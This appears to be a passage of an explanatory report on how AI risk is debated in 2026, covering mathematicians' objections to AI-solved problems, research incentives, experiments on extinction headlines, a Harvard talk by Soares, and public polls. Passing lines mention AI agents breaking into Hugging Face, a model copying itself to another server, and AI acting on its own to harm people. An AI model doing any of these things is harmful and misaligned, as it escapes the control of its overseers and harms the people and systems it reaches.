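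Anthropic, by contrast, dropped its commitments to pause whether or not its rivals did in February 2026. According to The Next Web, critics cited this in a November statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Anthropic may still have been worried about AI. Someone who fears AI may want to stop, or may want to stay ahead of less careful rivals, as many laboratory staff do. Commercial interest may settle which of these a company chooses.

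### The dispute over famous mathematical problems

AI companies often present solutions to famous problems as achievements. When an OpenAI model made a discovery in geometry in May 2026, the company called it "the first time" AI had solved such a prominent open problem on its own, Futurism reports. On 8 September, OpenAI announced that thousands of AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours.

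Three days later, 25 Fields medallists objected. One of them, Terence Tao, posted their declaration as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They accept that AI can solve major problems but argue that solving them is "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal, which is understanding.

Solving a famous problem used to show that someone had found a new idea, because nobody could solve it with existing methods. Other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying the idea until students could learn it from a textbook. If AI companies produce solutions faster than people can absorb them, the number of solved problems can rise without any gain in human understanding. Hugo Duminil-Copin, another signatory, said that airdropping someone onto the summit of Everest is very different from climbing it. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper had 166 pages but little of the explanation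 that mathematicians normally provide, according to *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI's methods*, an Economist article reprinted by Hindustan Times.

In June, the Leiden Declaration on AI and mathematics warned policymakers that technology companies had a strong commercial incentive to overstate what their products could do (The Next Web). By September, the mathematicians' complaint had changed, and the medallists were worried because the products worked.

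More than 7,200 people had signed the September declaration within five days, but not everyone agreed with it. Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) includes a reply by Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind. He argues that mathematicians have always built on theorems they haven't fully digested, and that some human proofs are already too long for one person to absorb. He thinks that learning a famous problem is easy for AI would itself be a discovery. M. Levent Doğan, a researcher in Munich, agrees that understanding is the goal. But he points out that universities have for decades rewarded people for the number of papers they publish, so he finds it strange to blame machines for becoming efficient at producing what universities asked for.

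Timothy Gowers, who also has a Fields Medal, declined to sign the letter. In his experience, some mathematicians mainly want understanding and solve problems to gain it, while others mainly want to solve problems and value understanding because it helps them do so. Gowers (2026) explains in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* that he didn't want to tell the second group, or himself, that their temperament was wrong. He does agree that mathematics is in a crisis.

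The medallists are probably right that a proof nobody has explained is worth less than one that people understand. Whether AI destroys that understanding depends on what happens after the proof appears. Mathematicians could still study it and write the textbook, but they have less reason to if universities mostly reward whoever proves a result first. In October, OpenAI and Anthropic each committed $5 million to a Simons Foundation programme that will help mathematicians examine and understand AI results (NDTV's *Simons Foundation, Anthropic, OpenAI Commit Rs 142 Crore To Help Mathematicians* (2026)). The companies may have wanted to repair their reputations, but the money will pay for the kind of work that the declaration asked people to value.

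The dispute doesn't fit neatly into either view of advanced AI. The medallists describe something closer to gradual disempowerment than to machines that disobey, since people would lose their part in an activity they care about. Like Sutton, they care most about understanding, and he too would be disappointed by a machine that produces correct answers without explaining anything.

### Commercial pressure, computing power and easy scores

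Companies have reasons to choose mathematical problems whether or not they are proud of the science. A computer can check a formal proof, and mathematicians already know which problems are hard. No comparable test can show that a model will still obey people when it is much more capable than they are. A laboratory that wants to impress investors or compare two models will find mathematics more convenient than alignment. Safety researchers also favor work that produces clear scores. The conference count includes 584 papers on adversarial robustness and red-teaming, where researchers can often report how many attacks on a model succeeded.

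Researchers also move towards methods that work. Gowers leads a group in Cambridge that has tried to make computers prove theorems by studying how humans do it. He says one of the group's main motivations has disappeared because language models can now prove interesting theorems without insights from human reasoning. He calls this swallowing "the bitter lesson", after an essay by Sutton which argues that general methods with a lot of computing power beat methods built on human knowledge. Gowers still thinks human reasoning is worth studying, but his reasons changed because of a technical result, not because he became more hopeful or more afraid.

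Access to computing power limits what all researchers can work on. Companies produced over 90% of notable AI models in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. A university researcher who wants to know how a frontier model acquires its aims during training usually can't train one to find out. Sutton and Bengio have both had to seek large sums of money. Bengio's LawZero will spend part of its government funding on its own computing centre, and Sutton says he needs a company because frontier research takes so many resources. He wants to share knowledge of intelligence with the world but accepts that Oak Lab will have to patent some ideas for a while.

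Employers can also overrule a researcher's preferences. Google DeepMind closed the Edmonton laboratory that Sutton helped to lead, and he moved to a start-up in 2023 without changing his beliefs. Some researchers at Google, Anthropic and OpenAI say that commercial pressure now outweighs safety concerns there, according to NDTV Profit's *Ex-Googlers Are Planning AI-Human Hybrid To Prevent Rogue Models*. If so, an engineer who worries about safety may still spend her week making a product faster because her job requires it.

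Belief seems to matter most for people who are free to act on it, such as Bengio and Tsimerman, whose reputations helped them attract money for a new subject. To learn how much it matters for other researchers, someone would have to ask them for their views and then follow what they publish over several years. The public AI Impacts data are anonymous, so they can't be used this way, but a future survey could ask respondents for permission to link their answers to their papers.

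## How the public responds to the two ways of talking about AI

Most people learn what AI researchers think from the news, not from surveys or papers. Critics of the warnings about disempowerment say this coverage distracts from the damage AI is already doing and flatters the companies that build it.

### The distraction objection

In 2023 the journal *Nature* published an editorial against talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial, mentions a *Washington Post* article quoting critics who considered claims about existential risk closer to religion than research.

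The objection that talk of future AI risks distracts from present harms assumes that attention is limited. A newspaper has one front page, and a parliament may pass only one AI law in a session. If both focus on machines that might one day escape control, people who lose a job offer because of biased hiring software will have to wait for news coverage and legal protection.

Some critics complain that warnings about AI flatter the companies building it, because a company whose product might end the world sounds very powerful. A future danger also costs the company nothing today, whereas a complaint about its hiring software could lead to a lawsuit. A harsher version of this criticism is that the warnings are marketing.

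### Headlines about extinction

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether warnings about AI's existential risks distract people from its immediate harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in total: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

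One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about AI's immediate dangers, a third about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The headlines were real, but ChatGPT had rewritten them in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone the same across groups.

Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various harms, how likely those harms are within ten years, and how great their impact would be. The table shows how the ratings of people who had read about existential threats differed from those of the control group.

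| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Difference | Significant after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential harm | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | Yes |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | Yes |
| Capability to cause immediate harm | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | No |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | No |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | No |
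| Impact of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | Narrowly missed |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | No |

The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. At the usual 5% threshold, three or four of them would look significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect.

The headlines made people slightly more concerned about existential harm. A difference of 0.28 is equivalent to 28 in every 100 readers moving up one point while the rest stayed the same. Only one result in the table suggests that reading about existential threats distracts people from immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential threats thought immediate harms would matter less, but this result did not appear again in the larger third experiment. In every group, people considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

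This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make readers stop caring about biased software or lost jobs. But people answered straight after reading, and years of such headlines might have a different effect. A participant can also rate both dangers nine out of ten, but a parliamentary committee with ten days of hearings has to divide that time between rogue AI and hiring software.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people humanise AI, similarly treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open the effects on funding, regulation and the choice of experts. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible. Testing this claim would mean counting hearings, grants and laws before and after a wave of warnings.

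### Which warnings move people

In a test reported in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), extinction stories were worse at getting people's attention than any other theme. This is evidence against the idea that they crowd out everything else, since stories that did so should be very good at getting attention.

The team wrote 18 messages about AI, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In October 2025 it tested them on 1,063 Americans. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs and children did best, and existential risk came last or second to last in most demographic groups.

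Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to connect a machine takeover with their own lives. The test can't show which explanation is right. It also only ranks the 18 messages against each other, so even the one that came last might have persuaded people to sign a petition.

The team belongs to organisations that want to mobilise the public, and it recommends campaigning on jobs and children to build support for controls on AI. Such a campaign may build that support, but a law that protects jobs won't necessarily keep people in control of AI. Paying to retrain lorry drivers, for example, wouldn't stop a model from copying itself to another server.

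### Optimistic messages

Researchers seem to have tested optimistic messages much less than warnings. All 18 of Trippenbach and colleagues' messages were about dangers. Hoes and Gilardi showed one group headlines about AI's benefits, but the main text of their paper gives estimated effects only for the headlines about existential threats. They have published their data, so other researchers could estimate the effects of the other headlines.

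Even those headlines don't quite test the achievement framing. "AI could help doctors find tumours earlier" tells readers that AI is useful, but doesn't invite them to admire what people have built, as "AI has proved the Riemann hypothesis" would. The Riemann headline might also frighten readers, because a machine that solved a problem mathematicians had failed to solve for more than 160 years would give them a new reason to believe that machines could outwit people. In the UCL survey of researchers, the belief that AGI is inevitable was associated with both enthusiasm and fear.

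A simple experiment could test whether the public reacts in the same way. One random group would read an account that presents the proof as a triumph, another would read one that presents it as a warning, and a third would read only the facts. All three would then say how proud and how worried they felt. If the triumphant version made people both prouder and more worried than the facts alone did, companies that celebrate their models' discoveries would be causing some of the fear they complain about.

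### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, about 180 people at Harvard attended an hour-long event on the argument that advanced AI would cause human extinction. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for 13 minutes about the book he co-wrote, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as the possibility that language models understand human values because they learn from human writing. Audience members then asked questions.

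Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after the event and published the results as *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. They used the AI Impacts question about extinction or severe disempowerment, but told respondents to assume that AI companies proceed "largely unimpeded". Respondents chose one of seven probability ranges instead of typing a number.

Before the talk, the median answer was in the 40–60% band, compared with 5% among the researchers who answered the original question in 2023. The added assumption probably raised the estimates because it rules out governments stepping in, and AI had also improved a great deal since 2023. But the main reason for the difference is likely that people who spend an evening at a talk with that title are already worried.

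Afterwards, the median had moved up to the 60–80% band. That sounds like a jump of 20 percentage points, but the mean rose by only about six, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people who completed both surveys, 54 stayed in the same band, 29 moved up and six moved down. How much people said they already knew made a large difference:

| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change (points) |
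|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

In the Harvard audience, newcomers to the subject changed their views most, whereas Field's short texts had hardly changed the views of the AI experts he sampled. However, the Harvard audience reported its earlier familiarity with the subject only after the event, and people who had just changed their minds might have decided that they had known little before. The fall among experts comes from two people.

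The study had no control group, so it can't separate the effect of Soares's arguments from other effects of the evening. Some people may have raised their answers because they knew what the speaker hoped for, although the survey was anonymous. Others might have changed their answers after any hour of thinking about AI. Kestin and Soares could have checked for these effects by randomly assigning half the audience to hear a critic instead. That critic could have drawn on El Louadi's *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), which goes through the book's argument step by step.

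Forty people answered only the first survey. If none of them changed their minds, the average rise across everyone who answered it would have been about four points instead of six. Soares also helped study the effect of his own talk, though the paper discloses the study's limits. The study shows that an hour of argument probably makes some interested people more worried, but it provides very little evidence about people who would never have come.

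### What people believed in September 2026

Six months later, Coxon's resignation brought similar warnings to a much larger audience. Days afterwards, between 13 and 15 September, the polling firm Public First surveyed adults in the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Spain and Germany for Politico.

About half of the respondents agreed that AI was already good enough and that developers should pause to reduce the risks. Support ranged from 45% in Germany to 51% in Britain, according to the Romanian site Digi24. Between 30% and 40% in each country preferred that development continue for the sake of "significant benefits".

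More than half of respondents in each of the six countries saw at least a "moderate" risk that AI would destroy humanity. In the United States, 17% thought AI would almost certainly do so, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, according to Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026). These groups add up to 63%, but "moderate" could mean one chance in three to one person and one in a thousand to another. Without the "moderate" group, the total is 37%. The Ukrainian site IrtaFax reports that between 22% and 33% of respondents across the six countries saw a very low risk or none.

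The poll also asked whether laboratory staff believed their warnings that AI could kill everyone or were making a "marketing move". In all six countries, people leaned towards thinking the staff were sincere. Americans who voted for Trump in 2024 were more likely than Harris voters to call the warnings marketing.

Believing that the staff were sincere didn't make people trust the companies. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September, 73% worried the companies weren't doing enough to prevent serious harm. In the same poll, 55% thought a slowdown would be good, while 13% thought it would be bad (both results from The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*). If the warnings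 were meant to flatter the companies, they don't seem to have worked on the American public, though investors may have reacted differently.

In an AP-NORC poll published in October, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast. About eight in ten said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). Many people therefore held both concerns.

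Nearer dangers worried more people than extinction did. An ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll found that 33% of Americans saw a high risk of human extinction from AI, while 73% saw a high risk of hacking and 65% saw a high risk of many jobs being lost (The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*). In the same poll, 62% saw a high risk of people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI. This suggests that slow losses of control may seem more real to people than sudden ones, though it isn't quite the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

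Like many researchers, the public has both hopes and fears about AI. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most Americans polled on 16–18 September worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. Most also expected AI to help with medical and scientific breakthroughs, and very few wanted to stop it altogether.

The six countries Politico covered are all Western, and attitudes toward AI can be much more favorable elsewhere. Chalfant (2026) reports in *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* that Gallup found more positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of 37 countries.

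### Did the warnings cause the fear?

Digi24's version of the Politico story says that panic has spread from Silicon Valley to Western countries. A single poll taken after the warnings can't show that, because it doesn't tell us how the same people would have answered in August.

Earlier polls suggest that much of the fear already existed. In a February and March survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), 42% of Americans expected AI to have negative effects on the country and 17% expected positive ones. GZERO Media (2026) reported in June that people polled in both rich and emerging economies often described AI "taking control" as a major source of anxiety. *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* (Sacchi and Buzzelli, 2026) reports that majorities in all 11 countries surveyed in spring 2024 already wanted an independent authority to oversee generative AI.

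The most useful comparisons come from polls that repeat the same question. In early October 2026, 62% of American voters told Reuters/Ipsos that AI could get out of control and put humankind's future at risk. Roughly the same share said so in August 2025, according to CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*. Answers to Quinnipiac's question about whether AI does more harm than good in daily life had also changed little since March.

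Some measures of public concern did rise. The share of Americans who thought AI was having a negative effect on society went from 36% in August to 39% in September, but the poll's margin of error was three points, so the change could be chance. In Britain, YouGov published *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* in the week of the warnings. Other things could also have made people more worried. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face that summer, American politicians were campaigning over data centres, and many people feared for their jobs.

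A flat line also doesn't prove that the warnings had no effect. They might have frightened some people while President Trump's talk of a "hoax" reassured others. They might also have changed how much people care rather than what they believe. In a poll from around the beginning of June, 27% of American voters thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). Coxon's resignation could have doubled the 6% without changing the 27%. Pollsters would have to ask both questions again to find out.

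About 69% of Americans said in September that they had followed the news about calls for a slowdown. Comparing them with the other 31% would not show whether the warnings changed people's views of AI, because people who already fear AI probably follow such news more closely. An experiment that showed the warnings to a random half of respondents would avoid this problem, though by mid-September it would have been hard to find people who had not already seen them.

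The wording of a question can also affect how worried the public appears. In the Quinnipiac poll, 73% were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. When YouGov asked people in several Western countries to pick the three most likely causes of human extinction from a list, 9–16% included robots or AI, while 53–65% chose nuclear war. These results are compatible, since someone can be "somewhat concerned" about AI and worry more about nuclear weapons.

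### Advice for people who talk about AI in public

Researchers who fear disempowerment should say plainly what they expect, how soon, and from which systems. A listener who doesn't realize that Coxon and Hubinger meant future models may think today's chatbots are about to kill everyone. Campaigners who follow Trippenbach and colleagues' advice and talk about jobs should do so because they care about jobs. If the public later learns that their real concern was extinction, it may trust them less on both issues.

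Hoes and Gilardi's participants could worry about both kinds of harm, so critics who worry about distraction have little reason to ask these researchers to keep quiet. They would do better to press editors and legislators to make time for present harms, since the objection hasn't yet been tested on those groups. Researchers who are proud of AI can help by describing exactly what a system did. Proving a famous theorem is a great result, but it doesn't show that the system can cure cancer or will obey people.

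Sceptics are right to object to numbers that suggest more knowledge than anyone has. At a protest in Brussels in September, Didier Coeurnelle of PauseAI Belgium was referring to Hubinger's estimate when he said that nobody would board a plane with a one-in-ten chance of exploding. Airlines can count flights and crashes, but Hubinger's figure is one informed person's judgement about something that has never happened. Still, the warnings would be too vague without any numbers.

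Reporters can give a risk estimate, say who made it and show how widely other estimates differ. For example, a story about the 2023 AI Impacts survey could report that the median estimate for the chance of an extremely bad outcome was 5%, and that one in ten respondents gave 25% or more.
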